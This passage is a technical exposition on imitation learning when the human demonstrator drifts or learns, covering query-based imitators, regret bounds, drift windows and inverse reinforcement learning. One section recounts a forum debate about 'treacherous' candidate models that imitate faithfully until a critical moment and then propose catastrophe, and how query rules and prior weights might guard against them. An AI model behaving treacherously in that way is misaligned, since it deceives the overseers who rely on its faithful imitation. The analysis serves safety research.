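where $o_t$ is what she observes after action $a_t$. This holds for every distribution, whether or not she changes along the way. The factors $P(a_t\mid h_{<t})$ together make up one function from histories to action probabilities, and that function is a policy in the sense of the theorems.

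A fixed policy that depends on the history can describe learning, just as it can describe the annotator's fatigue. The robot operators who halved their times on the flip-over task were following a single policy if their speed depended on how many attempts they had made, since the history contains the number of attempts. A fixed policy can even describe a change that nothing prompts, because the history's length gives the step number. For example, "refuse discounts up to email 500 and grant them afterwards" is a single fixed policy.

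Causes that leave no trace in the history enter as averages. If the representative's mood $m$ affects her replies, then

$$\pi^d(a\mid h)=\sum_m P(m\mid h)\,\pi_m(a\mid h)$$

where $\pi_m$ is how she acts in that mood. Her recent answers make some moods more probable than others, and the function shifts accordingly. (In the setup of Cohen and colleagues the history includes the query record, so the function can tell her answers from the imitator's.)

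So Theorems 1 to 3 still hold if the demonstrator learns, tires or has a change of heart, provided that $\Pi$ contained the rule by which she changes from the start, with a prior weight well above $\alpha$. In effect, this replaces the assumption of a fixed person with a weaker but still demanding assumption about realizability and the prior. No countable class contains every function of the history, so someone has to decide which ways of changing to include. The class of all linear-time programs is a generous choice, but the prior gives extremely little weight to any program long enough to describe a person. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many real settings and leave approximate versions to others.

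### What a change costs in prior weight

Cohen and colleagues do not calculate how much a change of habit weakens the guarantee, but it follows from their formulas. If a demonstrator changes once, at an unknown moment among 1,000 steps, the class needs a separate candidate for each possible moment. If these candidates equally split the weight that a single unchanging candidate would have had, the demonstrator's weight $w(\pi^d)$ falls by a factor of 1,000.

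To keep the failure probability in Theorem 2 the same, $\alpha$ has to fall by the same factor. Writing $\alpha=c\,w(\pi^d)$ for a constant $c$ such as 0.01 gives

$$S\approx\frac{24\,|\mathcal A|}{c^3\,w(\pi^d)^4}$$

The bounds on queries and on imitation error therefore grow by a factor of $1{,}000^4=10^{12}$. Each extra bit of program length needed to describe how she changes multiplies both bounds by 16.

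The penalty for an ordinary Bayesian predictor is far smaller. It averages all the candidates by weight, so the probability it gives to the whole record is at least $w(\pi^d)$ times the probability that the true policy gives it. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of the true policy by at most $\ln(1/w(\pi^d))$. Dividing the weight by 1,000 raises this limit by $\ln 1{,}000\approx6.9$ for the entire run, the same as the log loss from giving a single observed action a probability of one in a thousand.

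The gap widens with more changes. If the demonstrator changes ten times at unknown moments in 1,000 steps, there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible sets of moments. The Bayesian predictor's limit rises by 54, while the bound $S$ grows by a factor of roughly $10^{94}$. If she keeps changing unpredictably forever, almost every possible sequence of change times has a prior weight of zero, and Theorems 1 to 3 don't cover those sequences.

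Taking the minimum makes the imitator more cautious. An average over candidates gives some probability to anything that any candidate would do, including things the demonstrator would never do, whereas the minimum gives those things no probability as long as the true policy is in the top set. The drawback is that a single candidate that disagrees with the others can force a query, so the imitator has to eliminate such candidates one by one, while in an average the others would outweigh them.

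Training in advance does little to improve the guarantee when the demonstrator changes after training ends. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a stretch in which the demonstrator chooses every action, and treating the resulting weights as the new prior. This works well when the other candidate policies make mistakes early, but they note that it works badly when many candidates each disagree with the true policy at a different single step. Candidates that differ only in when the demonstrator changes have a similar structure. After 200 steps of training, "changes at 500" and "changes at 900" have made the same predictions as "never changes", so the data cannot raise the weight of one relative to the others.

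Adding a single averaged policy to the class, one that treats the moment of change as random, as the formula for moods does, would avoid the factor of 1,000. This is legitimate, but the theorems then guarantee that the imitator is close to a forecast of her rather than to her actual behavior. At step 500, with no recent answers from her, that forecast is an even blend of her old habit and her new one, which is never how she acts.

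### A change of habit at step 20,000

The travel agency example is simple enough to work out these effects by hand. Cohen and colleagues did not test it with a demonstrator who changes, so the figures below are expected values calculated from their setup. Suppose the demonstrator asks for vegetarian options for client 1 with probability 1/3 until step 20,000 and 2/3 from then on.

With the original 531,441 candidates, the imitator does not adapt to the change. By step 20,000, client 1 has made about 5,000 requests, and the imitator has long since stopped querying the demonstrator about that client because the surviving candidates all agree. Without queries, the weights stay fixed however long she has been behaving differently, so the imitator keeps her old habit for client 1's remaining 3,200 or so requests. If the client's taste changed when her habit did, and the client judged only the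 restaurants chosen since then, the client would quit after about 20 of them, or some 80 steps.

We can add variants of each original candidate to the class, one for each of the 32,768 steps. Each variant swaps 1/3 and 2/3 in the candidate's probability only at that step, and the variants share half of the original's weight. The true policy then has a prior weight of about $2.9\times10^{-11}$. That is still far above $\alpha=10^{-14}$, so by Theorem 2 the true policy leaves the top set with probability at most 0.035%.

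Whenever client 1 makes a request, in one of the variants she changed a moment ago, and none of her answers has yet counted against that variant. It stays in the top set and predicts a different answer from the unchanged candidate, so the imitator queries with probability 1/3. When she does change, her answers begin to favor the right variant. After about 185 answers, or 2,200 steps, the candidate with her old habit has dropped out of the top set, and the imitator follows her new habit.

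The same class fails if the variants get too little weight. Suppose they have only $10^{-10}$ of the original's weight in total. Each one then has about $3\times10^{-15}$ of it, which is below $\alpha$, so none of them ever enters the top set. Realizability holds because the class contains exactly what she does, but $\alpha$ is greater than $w(\pi^d)$, so Theorem 2 gives no guarantee.

| Candidates for a change in her habit | Queries on client 1's requests before the change, once learned | Vegetarian share just after the change (hers is 0.67) | Vegetarian share from about step 22,200 |
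|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Half the weight | One in three | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| $10^{-10}$ of the weight | None | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Watching for a change in the demonstrator takes about 2,200 queries over the run, compared with 487 otherwise. That is far below the worst case of $10^{12}$, but most of the extra queries come before she changes and would be needed even if she never did. They also cover only one possible change, in one of 12 probabilities.

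In an endless run, the imitator cannot stay alert to changes in the demonstrator. The weights on the infinitely many possible times of a change must add up to at most 1, so from some step onwards every later change has a weight below $\alpha$. Queries then become rarer, as Theorem 1 requires, and the imitator will miss any change after that point.

### The dispute over prior weight

Cohen announced these results on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. One long argument in the comments under michaelcohen (2021), *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, was about prior weight. The commenters were worried about a "treacherous" candidate, which predicts the demonstrator perfectly until a critical moment and then proposes something catastrophic, rather than about a person who changes. For the imitator's weights, however, the problem is the same. A candidate that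 turns treacherous at step 500 and one that describes a person who changes at step 500 both match the record through step 499, and only a query can show which of them, if either, is right.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, began with a hard case that has $N$ candidates, one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. At each ordinary decision, a different wrong candidate dissents from the correct action. At one unknown decision, all the wrong candidates propose the same catastrophe. The imitator can't tell the decisions apart in advance, so it has to query at all $N$. The number of queries then grows as $1/w(\pi^d)$, where one would hope for growth as $\log(1/w(\pi^d))$. Christiano thought the weight of a correct model of a person was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$, in which case even logarithmic growth would mean a large number of queries, and growth as $1/w(\pi^d)$ would be hopeless.

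Cohen agreed that the case was valid and said his own bound was even worse, but he doubted that the case would arise in practice. If the first thing the imitator sees is a paragraph of text, he argued, at least half of the heavier candidates will have predicted a different paragraph, and the weight on the truth will grow quickly while that continues. Once only good predictors are left, what matters is the ratio of the weight on treacherous candidates to the weight on the true one. Christiano replied that the safety case would then rest on this informal step, which the theorem doesn't cover. He also thought the ratio could be enormous. If descriptions of a person run to a trillion bits, a treacherous one could easily be 100 bits shorter than the intended one, which would make the ratio $2^{100}$. Neither had a proof of which would be shorter. Cohen guessed that treacherous candidates are longer,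 since they have to compute both what the person would do and when to betray. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, for example if it generates the subroutine before running it.

The optimistic half of Cohen's argument is weaker for a person who changes. Early data eliminate candidates that describe her badly, but they can't eliminate candidates that are wrong only about how she will change, because those describe her present behavior as well as the truth does.

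Another commenter, Koen Holtman, showed how much the choice of $\alpha$ matters. Suppose $10^{10}$ candidates have equal weight and have all agreed so far. With $\alpha=10^{-4}$, the top set has room for only $10^4$ of them, chosen arbitrarily, so it almost certainly leaves out the true policy. If the other candidates all depart from the true policy in the same way at the same step, the top set still agrees and no query is made. With $\alpha$ below $10^{-10}$, every candidate gets in, and the true policy's disagreement triggers a query at that step.

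Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a way to need fewer queries. In her simplified version there are two actions, 0 and 1, and every candidate is deterministic. The correct candidate has prior weight at least $\delta$, and the imitator discards any candidate with less. Treacherous candidates have a total weight of at most $\epsilon$. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the total prior weights of the candidates that predict 0 and 1, counting only those that the demonstrator's answers have not contradicted. The imitator chooses 0 if $p_0>p_1+\epsilon$ or if no remaining candidate predicts 1, chooses 1 if the reverse holds, and otherwise queries. Treacherous candidates can never decide the action on their own, because the chosen side must either lead by more than their total weight or include every remaining candidate, among them the correct one.

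The full text of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* gives her count. As long as the remaining weight is much larger than $\epsilon$, each query eliminates about half of it, which takes about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ queries. After that, each query eliminates at least one candidate, and there are at most about $\epsilon/\delta$ left. The total is of the order of

$$\log\frac1\epsilon+\frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

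Christiano accepted this for deterministic people. For people who act partly at random, he expected something like $\epsilon^2/\delta^2$, since treachery could then consist of small shifts in probability. He was still concerned that $\epsilon/\delta$ might be $2^{100}$ or more, and that practical learning methods tend to run a single candidate, while this method has to run many. Cohen suspected that the random case might be harder than it looked, because probabilities that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite sum.

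Kosoy's rule saves queries by ignoring minorities of candidates, so the imitator can keep choosing outdated actions after the person changes. Suppose a demonstrator always chooses 0 until step 500 and 1 from then on. The prior gives half its weight to "never changes" and splits the rest equally among 1,000 possible moments of change. At step $t$, the candidates that have already switched hold $t/2{,}000$ of the weight, so under Kosoy's rule with $\epsilon=0.01$ the imitator doesn't query until step 990. It chooses the outdated action 490 times before a single answer corrects it. The rule of Cohen and colleagues, with $\alpha=10^{-5}$, queries at each of the first 500 steps, because there is always a candidate that switches at exactly that step. It never chooses an outdated action, and it never queries again after step 500.

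Her proposal is consistent with her assumption that any prediction drawn only from non-treacherous candidates is safe. An honest predictor that knew the odds would also have kept choosing 0. Whether 490 outdated actions are safe depends on why the demonstrator changed. They do little harm if the demonstrator now just prefers another greeting, but they may be harmful if the demonstrator stopped after discovering that the old action was dangerous.

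## How much error does a drifting demonstrator add to the bounds?

DAgger's guarantee still holds when the demonstrator drifts, but it can become weak. It rests on a result from online learning that, for suitable loss functions, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best single policy in $\Pi$, whatever labels arrive. If the demonstrator changes her mind, though, even the best single policy may imitate her poorly.

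Suppose the sales representative ends her first 500 emails with "Kind regards" and her next 500 with "Best wishes". The imitator drafts every email, and she corrects the sign-off. There are two candidate policies, and each uses one of the sign-offs throughout. Both are wrong 500 times out of 1,000, so an imitator that is wrong half the time has zero regret. One such imitator picks whichever sign-off she has used most often so far. If it guesses the first email correctly, it is right up to email 500 and wrong on every email after that, because even at email 1,000 the old sign-off leads by 500 to 499.

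### Static and dynamic regret

Theorists call regret against one policy for the whole run *static regret*. *Dynamic regret* compares the learner in each round with the best policy for that round. Write $f_i(\theta)$ for the loss in round $i$ of the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\theta_i$ for the imitator's parameters in that round. Over $N$ rounds,

$$R_S=\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i(\theta_i)-\min_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i(\theta),\qquad R_D=\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i(\theta_i)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_\theta f_i(\theta)$$

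In the sign-off example, the static regret is 0 and the dynamic regret is 500, because for each email one of the two candidates is right.

*Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between static and dynamic regret with a self-driving car. A car with low static regret does well on average over the situations it met in training, so it may be good at keeping to its lane but bad at avoiding collisions. A car with low dynamic regret does about as well as its policy class allows in the situations it actually meets.

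Dynamic regret is never smaller than static regret, and no method can keep it low in general. Suppose the representative tossed a coin before each email to choose the sign-off. For each email, some candidate would be right in hindsight, but no imitator could expect to be right more than half the time. Dynamic regret measured on single labels can therefore be high even when her policy never changes. It is informative about drift only if each round's loss is an average over her probabilities.

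### A demonstrator who settles down

Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, study demonstrators who change for a while and then converge, such as a person getting used to the controls of a robot. The procedure is that of DAgger, except that the demonstrator now has an index: $\psi_i$ is the rule by which she labels in round $i$. The loss is the average squared distance between the imitator's action and hers:

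$$l_i(\pi_\theta,\psi)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\pi_\theta(s_t^i)-\psi(s_t^i)\big\|^2\right]$$

The expectation is over the trajectories that the imitator produces in round $i$, and $T$ is the number of steps in each.

The theorem requires a distance measure on actions, with a finite largest distance, the diameter $\delta$. The loss must also be strongly convex in the parameters, meaning it curves upward at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. A linear policy trained with a suitable penalty on large parameters meets this condition, but a neural network generally does not.

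Balakrishna and colleagues judge the imitator by the last demonstrator, $\psi_N$, even though the labels from earlier rounds came from her predecessors. Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the static regret measured with her labels:

$$R_S(\psi_N)\;\le\;R_S\big((\psi_i)_{i=1}^N\big)+4\delta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\psi_N(s_t^i)-\psi_i(s_t^i)\big\|\right]$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary regret, computed with the labels the imitator received. DAgger and similar algorithms keep it growing more slowly than $N$. The second term is the error added by drift, which is the average gap between each round's demonstrator and the last one, summed over all rounds.

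The proof swaps one set of labels for the other. Replacing $\psi_i$ by $\psi_N$ changes the imitator's loss in round $i$, and it also changes the loss of the comparison policy. Each change is a difference between two squared distances, which is at most $2\delta$ times the gap between the labels, so the two together cost at most $4\delta$ times the gap. This is more generous than it needs to be. If $x$ is the imitator's action, $y$ the comparison policy's, $a$ the label from round $i$ and $b$ the last demonstrator's label, then expanding the squares gives

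$$\|x-b\|^2-\|x-a\|^2+\|y-a\|^2-\|y-b\|^2=2\,(x-y)\cdot(a-b)$$

which is at most $2\delta$ times the gap. The factor of 4 can therefore be 2.

Balakrishna and colleagues prove as a corollary that the added regret per round goes to zero if every later demonstrator stays within $f_i$ of $\psi_i$ in every situation and $f_i$ goes to zero. This holds because the average of the $f_i$ then goes to zero too. They note that it would be enough for the gap to shrink on average in the situations the imitator actually reaches, so a demonstrator may keep changing her mind about the rest. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a similar assumption about a person who is still learning what she wants, requiring her summed estimation errors to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

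For example, suppose the action is the discount the representative offers, from 0 for none to 1 for giving the product away. Then $\delta=1$, and the largest possible loss in a round is also 1. The table gives the added term per round, including the theorem's factor of 4.

| How the demonstrator changes | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| In round $i$ she is $1/\sqrt i$ away from her final habit | 0.25 | 0.08 |
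| In every round she is 0.1 away from her final habit | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| She changes once, by 0.5, after round 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| She moves by 0.0001 every round in the same direction | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| She goes from one extreme to the other halfway through | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When the gaps shrink as $1/\sqrt i$, they add up to about $2\sqrt N$, so the term per round is about $8/\sqrt N$ and goes to zero slowly. The term from a single early change also goes to zero, because its total is fixed while the number of rounds grows. A gap that stays at 0.1 adds 0.4 to the bound however many rounds there are, which makes the bound weak because the loss is at most 1. The entries of 2.0 exceed the largest possible loss, so the bound gives no information there.

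The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the representative offered 20% in every round except the last, when she offered 30%. An imitator that always offered 20% would lose 0.1² = 0.01 per round by her final standard, while the theorem allows 0.4. The theorem allows more because it also covers imitators whose actions are far from the comparison policy's, and for them the same gap in the labels adds more loss. The table shows when the guarantee weakens, but it overstates how badly an imitator would do in an easy case like this one.

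It is hard to check whether real people satisfy the corollary's assumption, because it concerns how they will behave in all future rounds. The robot operators who were still getting faster at the flip-over task in their last block would presumably level off eventually, so the assumption is plausible for skills like this one. It is much less plausible for the representative's discounts, which could stay steady for three years and then change with the next commission plan. Balakrishna and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires only that the demonstrator converge, and that good performance also requires her labels to improve.

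A second mismatch with people is that each $\psi_i$ always gives the same action in a given situation. A representative who offers 10% or 20% at random would seem to change her policy in half of all rounds. We can avoid this by letting $\psi_i$ stand for her average offer. With squared loss, her randomness around that average adds the same amount to every policy's loss, so it cancels when we subtract one policy's loss from another's. However, the imitator then learns to offer the average, 15%, which she never offers.

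#### The version for dynamic regret

Static regret has another weakness, since the best single policy may fit her labels badly over the whole mixture of situations. Balakrishna and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, for dynamic regret. It compares the learner in each round with the policy that comes closest to the last demonstrator in that round's situations. The last demonstrator, $\psi_N$, is used in every round, and the drift term is the same as before.

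This theorem also requires an environment in which the distribution of the imitator's trajectories changes at a rate of at most $\eta$ as its parameters change. The curvature $\alpha$ of the loss must exceed $4G\eta\sup\|a\|$, where $G$ bounds how fast the policy's actions change with its parameters and $\sup\|a\|$ is the size of the largest action. Under these conditions, the learner can simply adopt the best policy for the newest labels alone in each round.

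The argument follows the distance that the best policy moves between rounds. Let $\lambda=4G\eta\sup\|a\|/\alpha$, which is less than 1. The move in one round is at most $\lambda$ times the previous move, plus $2Gf_i/\alpha$ because the demonstrator has moved as well. The first part dies out by itself. Summed over all rounds, the second part is at most

$$\frac{2G}{\alpha(1-\lambda)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i$$

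Drift therefore adds to this bound twice, because the imitator trained on outdated labels and because the best policy for the current labels keeps changing. The second effect can be much larger than the first when $\lambda$ is close to 1, so an imitator whose errors strongly change what it encounters next needs a steadier demonstrator.

#### The experiments

Balakrishna and colleagues motivate their theorem with people, but the improving demonstrator in their experiments is PETS, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns how a robot responds to commands and uses this to plan. PETS labeled the situations the imitator reached, and it improved by training on the same data. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, the imitator nearly matched PETS and ran up to 80 times faster. On one of these tasks, the imitator ran 100 episodes in 0.29 seconds, compared with 24.8 for PETS. It also caught up with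 PETS on a physical surgical robot, though more slowly on the harder two-arm task.

The results suggest that the method is robust, since it worked with neural networks and with PETS's partly random labels, neither of which the theorem covers. They are weaker evidence about human demonstrators, because an algorithm that fits a model of a fixed robot to more and more data has good reason to converge. The experiments also measured task reward, which shows that the imitator kept up but not how quickly the labels settled.

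### A demonstrator who never settles

The corollary doesn't cover a representative whose behavior keeps changing a little every round. More data make her bound worse, because the oldest labels get further and further from what she does now. An imitator meant to copy her current behavior has to discard old labels. Theorists including David Helmbold, Philip Long and Peter Bartlett have studied this problem, known as learning a drifting concept, since the early 1990s.

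The central trade-off fits in one line. If the imitator trains on the $n$ most recent labels, its error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac dn}+g\,n$$

Here $d$ measures how large the set of candidates is. It plays the part of $\log|\Pi|$, so $d=10$ corresponds to about 22,000 candidates. The *drift rate* $g$ is the most that her probabilities can move from one label to the next. The first term is the error from having too few labels. The second is the error from stale ones, since her probabilities may have moved by $gn$ since the oldest label in the window. Setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

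$$n=\left(\frac{d}{4g^2}\right)^{1/3},\qquad \text{error}=3gn\approx1.9\,(dg)^{1/3}$$

With $d=10$ and $g=0.0001$, the best window is about 630 labels and the error is about 0.19. At this drift rate, a demonstrator can go from never doing something to always doing it over 10,000 emails, which takes about a year at 40 emails per working day. The best window then covers the last 16 working days. Training on all 10,000 emails would give an error above 1, and training on only the last 100 would give 0.33. These figures leave out constants, so they show how the error scales but don't predict its size in a real system.

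The error no longer shrinks as records accumulate, and halving it requires drift eight times slower. A demonstrator who always gives the same answer in the same situation is easier to follow. If some candidate matches her exactly at each moment, the first term becomes $d/n$, the best window is $\sqrt{d/g}$ labels, and the error is $2\sqrt{dg}$.

| Drift per label | Partly random demonstrator: window | Error | Deterministic demonstrator: window | Error |
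|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 136 | 0.41 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 0.0001 | 630 | 0.19 | 316 | 0.06 |
| 0.00001 | 2,924 | 0.09 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

The drift rate measures how far the demonstrator moves between labels, so it is higher when the imitator seldom asks for them. If the representative labels only 4% of her emails, roughly the share of requests that reached the demonstrator in the travel agency example, she moves 25 times as far between labels. The window then shrinks to about 74 labels, and the error for a partly random demonstrator rises from 0.19 to 0.55. An imitator that asks less and less often will therefore have trouble tracking a person who keeps changing.

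A company with recorded threads faces the same choice. With 10,000 threads and a million candidates, the bound of Foster and colleagues came to 1.4 percentage points of sales. If the representative started handling one thread in ten differently after thread 5,000, even an imitator that reproduced the whole record perfectly could sell up to 5 points less often than she does today, because half of the record describes how she used to work. If the company drops the first 5,000 threads, the bound rises to 2.8 points, with nothing added for drift. Dropping them gives a smaller total error bound here, but the company can only do this if somebody knows when she changed.

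*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) gives a method for deterministic labels that adapts its window to the drift without needing the drift rate in advance. Roughly, it uses the longest stretch of recent labels that a single candidate can fit with about $d$ mistakes. The window grows while the demonstrator is steady and shrinks when she changes quickly, because her old labels soon contradict the new ones. Faster change increases the error bound but doesn't require a different algorithm.

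The best possible rate depends on the pattern of change as well as its total amount. Srikanth and Aggarwal (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching Under Distribution Drift*, study generative models that have to track a moving target, where the model must be chosen before each new batch of data arrives. Their method keeps several models trained from different starting points, and shifts weight towards those that have predicted recent batches well. It isn't told how much drift to expect. Leaving out logarithms, constants and approximation errors, its dynamic regret over $T$ rounds is the smaller of

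$$N_\mu+1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+T^{1/3}\,V_\mu^{2/3}$$

where $N_\mu$ is the number of times the target moves and $V_\mu$ is the total distance it covers. They also prove lower bounds showing that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

The exponents follow from the window argument. Under squared loss, a prediction that is off by $gn$ has a loss of $(gn)^2$, so the imitator chooses $n$ to minimize $d/n+(gn)^2$, and the error per round is proportional to $g^{2/3}$. Over $T$ rounds with a total drift of $V=gT$, this adds up to $T^{1/3}V^{2/3}$. The expression is about 22 for a target that covers a distance of 1 in 10,000 equal steps, and 2 for a target that covers the same distance in one jump. By this measure, a person who adopts a new commission plan overnight is far easier to imitate than one whose standards slip a little every day.

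### Keeping some weight on other habits

Windows discard old labels entirely. An imitator can instead keep all its candidate predictors and shift weight among them as the demonstrator changes. Online learning theorists call this problem *tracking the best expert*, where "expert" means a candidate predictor, not the demonstrator. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth (1998) gave the classical treatment.

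For example, an ordinary Bayesian imitator might weigh two models of how the representative answers discount requests. In the first she agrees with probability 0.1, and in the second with probability 0.6. Her true probability is 0.1 for the first 500 emails and 0.6 after that. She corrects every draft, so the imitator sees all her answers. Before the switch, the evidence favors the first model by about 0.55 units of log probability per email, which adds up to about 275 by email 500. After the switch, this lead shrinks by about 0.75 per email, so the second model needs roughly 370 emails to catch up.

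The remedy associated with Herbster and Warmuth moves a small share of each candidate's weight to the others after every step. With a share of 1%, the second candidate's weight never falls below 1%, so it has to make up a factor of 99, or 4.6 units, which takes about six emails.

The arithmetic of prior weights gives the cost. Sharing amounts to putting a prior on whole sequences of habits, in which she switches at each step with probability $s$. With $M$ candidates and $k$ switches in $T$ steps, the total log loss exceeds that of the true sequence by at most

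$$\ln M+k\ln(M-1)+k\ln\frac1s+(T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-s}$$

For two candidates, 1,000 emails and a share of 1%, the limit is about 57 if she switches ten times and about 11 if she never switches. Nearly all of the 11 comes from the last term, which adds about 0.01 per email for as long as the imitator runs, because it keeps allowing for changes. In an endless run, the total excess loss with sharing therefore grows without limit, and the imitator's forecasts never fully converge even for a demonstrator who has permanently stopped changing. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, eventually stops checking for changes in an endless run.

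### Who moves in recent work

An imitation paper with "dynamic regret" in its title may still assume a fixed demonstrator. In the analysis of Lee and colleagues, the demonstrator is one policy throughout, and the rounds differ only because changes in the imitator's policy change the situations it reaches. This is a milder problem than a changing demonstrator, because the imitator's designers can limit how far each update moves the policy but have no such control over a person.

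*Faithful Dynamic Imitation Learning from Human Intervention with Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Ling, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a closer case, in which a human watches a simulated car and takes over when it drives badly. Its dynamic regret compares the imitator in each round with the best policy for that round's data, which include the human's corrections. These data change as the imitator improves, so the method retrains several learners from different restart points and reweights them. People also react late, so the record includes stretches the human would have driven differently. The paper corrects for this as a flaw in the data, and its stated target is a single human expert policy. If the supervisor came to trust the car more and waited longer before taking over, the restarts might track the new behavior to some extent, but the framework would treat it as part of the shifting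 data, not as a change in the person to copy.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* that existing methods for training one neural network from another, in which a student network acts and a teacher network scores or corrects it, also assume a fixed teacher that has finished training. Their own teacher keeps learning alongside the student, but from a fixed set of expert demonstrations, so the expert's behavior does not change during training. The demonstrator's choice probabilities do change in *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), where an observer sees the choices, but not the rewards, of an algorithm that is still learning which option gives the best rewards.

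## Does it help to model the demonstrator as someone who is learning?

The tracking methods above treat a demonstrator's old behavior as out of date. But if she changed because she was learning, her old behavior is still useful, because the way she changed shows what she was responding to. An imitator that pools all her data without accounting for the change copies an average of her earlier and later behavior.

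### What a copy of pooled records does

Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left for her first 100 laps of a test track and on the right for the next 100. Her car passes about 2 meters from the obstacle's center, with a standard deviation of 0.3 meters, and crashes only if it comes within 1 meter. On either side, she would crash about once in 2,300 laps. An imitator trained on all 200 laps to minimize squared error learns the average path, which runs through the obstacle.

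Fitting a bell curve to the records doesn't help much. The variance of her position $a$ in the situation $s$ is the variance within each habit $\pi$ plus the variance between the two habits:

$$\mathrm{Var}[a\mid s]=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}[a\mid\pi,s]\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big[\mathbb E[a\mid\pi,s]\big]=0.3^2+2^2=4.09$$

A car that draws its position from a bell curve with this variance, centered on the obstacle, crashes on 38% of laps.

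An imitator that chooses between "left" and "right" does better, because it learns to pick each side half the time. If it chooses once per lap, every lap resembles something she once did, though half of them differ from what she does now. If it chooses several times on the way to the obstacle, it can still crash, because five independent choices all agree in only one lap out of 16 on average. But if the camera image shows that the car has already begun to turn left, the matching records all come from her first 100 laps, so the imitator keeps going left.

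*Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) describes the same averaging for two demonstrators who disagree. The imitator learns a mean distribution over actions that is far from both demonstrators' own distributions, and if it queries whenever it is uncertain, it will probably keep querying forever. The paper proposes learning a separate policy for each demonstrator, using labels that identify who gave each answer. For a single demonstrator who changes over time, dates could serve as these labels if somebody knew roughly when she changed.

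Another response is to settle for the demonstrator's average behavior and prove a weaker guarantee. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, point out that human behavior may not be stationary or fit any simple class of policies. Their theorem does not assume realizability, and it bounds only the difference in expected reward. But it restricts the environment by requiring the long-run value of every action, under any policy, to be a linear function of features that the imitator knows.

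The proof relies on how often the demonstrator reaches each situation and what she does there, and these frequencies exist even if her policy depends on the whole history. The driver's pooled laps have the same frequencies as those of someone who tosses a coin before each lap to choose a side. The theorem therefore covers her, but it compares the imitator with her average performance over both periods. If she finished 60% of laps cleanly in the first half and 90% in the second, the imitator has to come close to 75%.

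### Working out what a learner wants

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system tries to infer what a person wants instead of copying what she does. It considers many possible reward functions and looks for the one that best explains her behavior. Standard versions assume that she already knows how to get what she wants, apart from some random errors, and that she follows a fixed policy.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, replace this fixed policy with a model of a learner. The model has three parts: a set of parameters $w$, such as the learner's estimates of how well each action pays, a rule that turns the parameters into a policy, and a rule $L$ that updates them after each demonstration. For every candidate reward $\theta$, the observer simulates one learner who receives that reward. After demonstrations $\tau_0,\dots,\tau_n$,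 the probability of $\theta$ is

$$P(\theta\mid\tau_0,\dots,\tau_n)\;\propto\;P_0(\theta)\prod_{i=0}^{n}\;\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{w_i(\theta)}(a\mid s),\qquad w_{i+1}(\theta)=L\big(w_i(\theta),\tau_i\big)$$

The simulated learners all see what the demonstrator did, but each draws the lesson that its own reward would teach.

Their simplest example has two actions. The first usually leads to an apple and the second to a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the outcome is swapped. An observer watches the demonstrator choose twice and tries to infer which fruit she prefers. A settled demonstrator knows the odds and tends to choose the action that favors her fruit. A learner doesn't yet know which action favors which fruit, so the observer learns nothing from her first choice. Her second choice is informative because she tends to repeat an action that brought the fruit she likes and avoid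 one that brought the other.

Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, and each demonstrator chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is the value she expects from it. The learner expects an action to be worth what it brought last time, or 0 if she hasn't tried it. The table shows how much information the two attempts give about the demonstrator's preference, out of a possible 1 bit.

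| Probability that the outcome is swapped | Settled demonstrator | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.06 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.16 bits |

At 0.5, a settled demonstrator's choice has no effect on the fruit she gets, so her choice doesn't depend on what she likes. A demonstrator who is still learning doesn't know this, and the observer can watch how she reacts to what she gets.

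Giles and Chan then simulated a 5 by 5 grid with two reward squares, each worth 0 to 4 points, so there were 25 possible rewards, each with a starting probability of 4%. They ran each comparison 150 times. A learner could reveal more than a settled demonstrator when both acted quite randomly, but the settled demonstrator revealed more when they acted more consistently.

Observers inferred the reward poorly when they assumed the wrong kind of demonstrator. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that treated the learner as settled gave the true reward a probability of just over 4%, and one that treated a settled demonstrator as a learner did about as badly. The earliest demonstrations misled the observer most. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practice before they are recorded, as the students in *How to Train Your Robots?* did.

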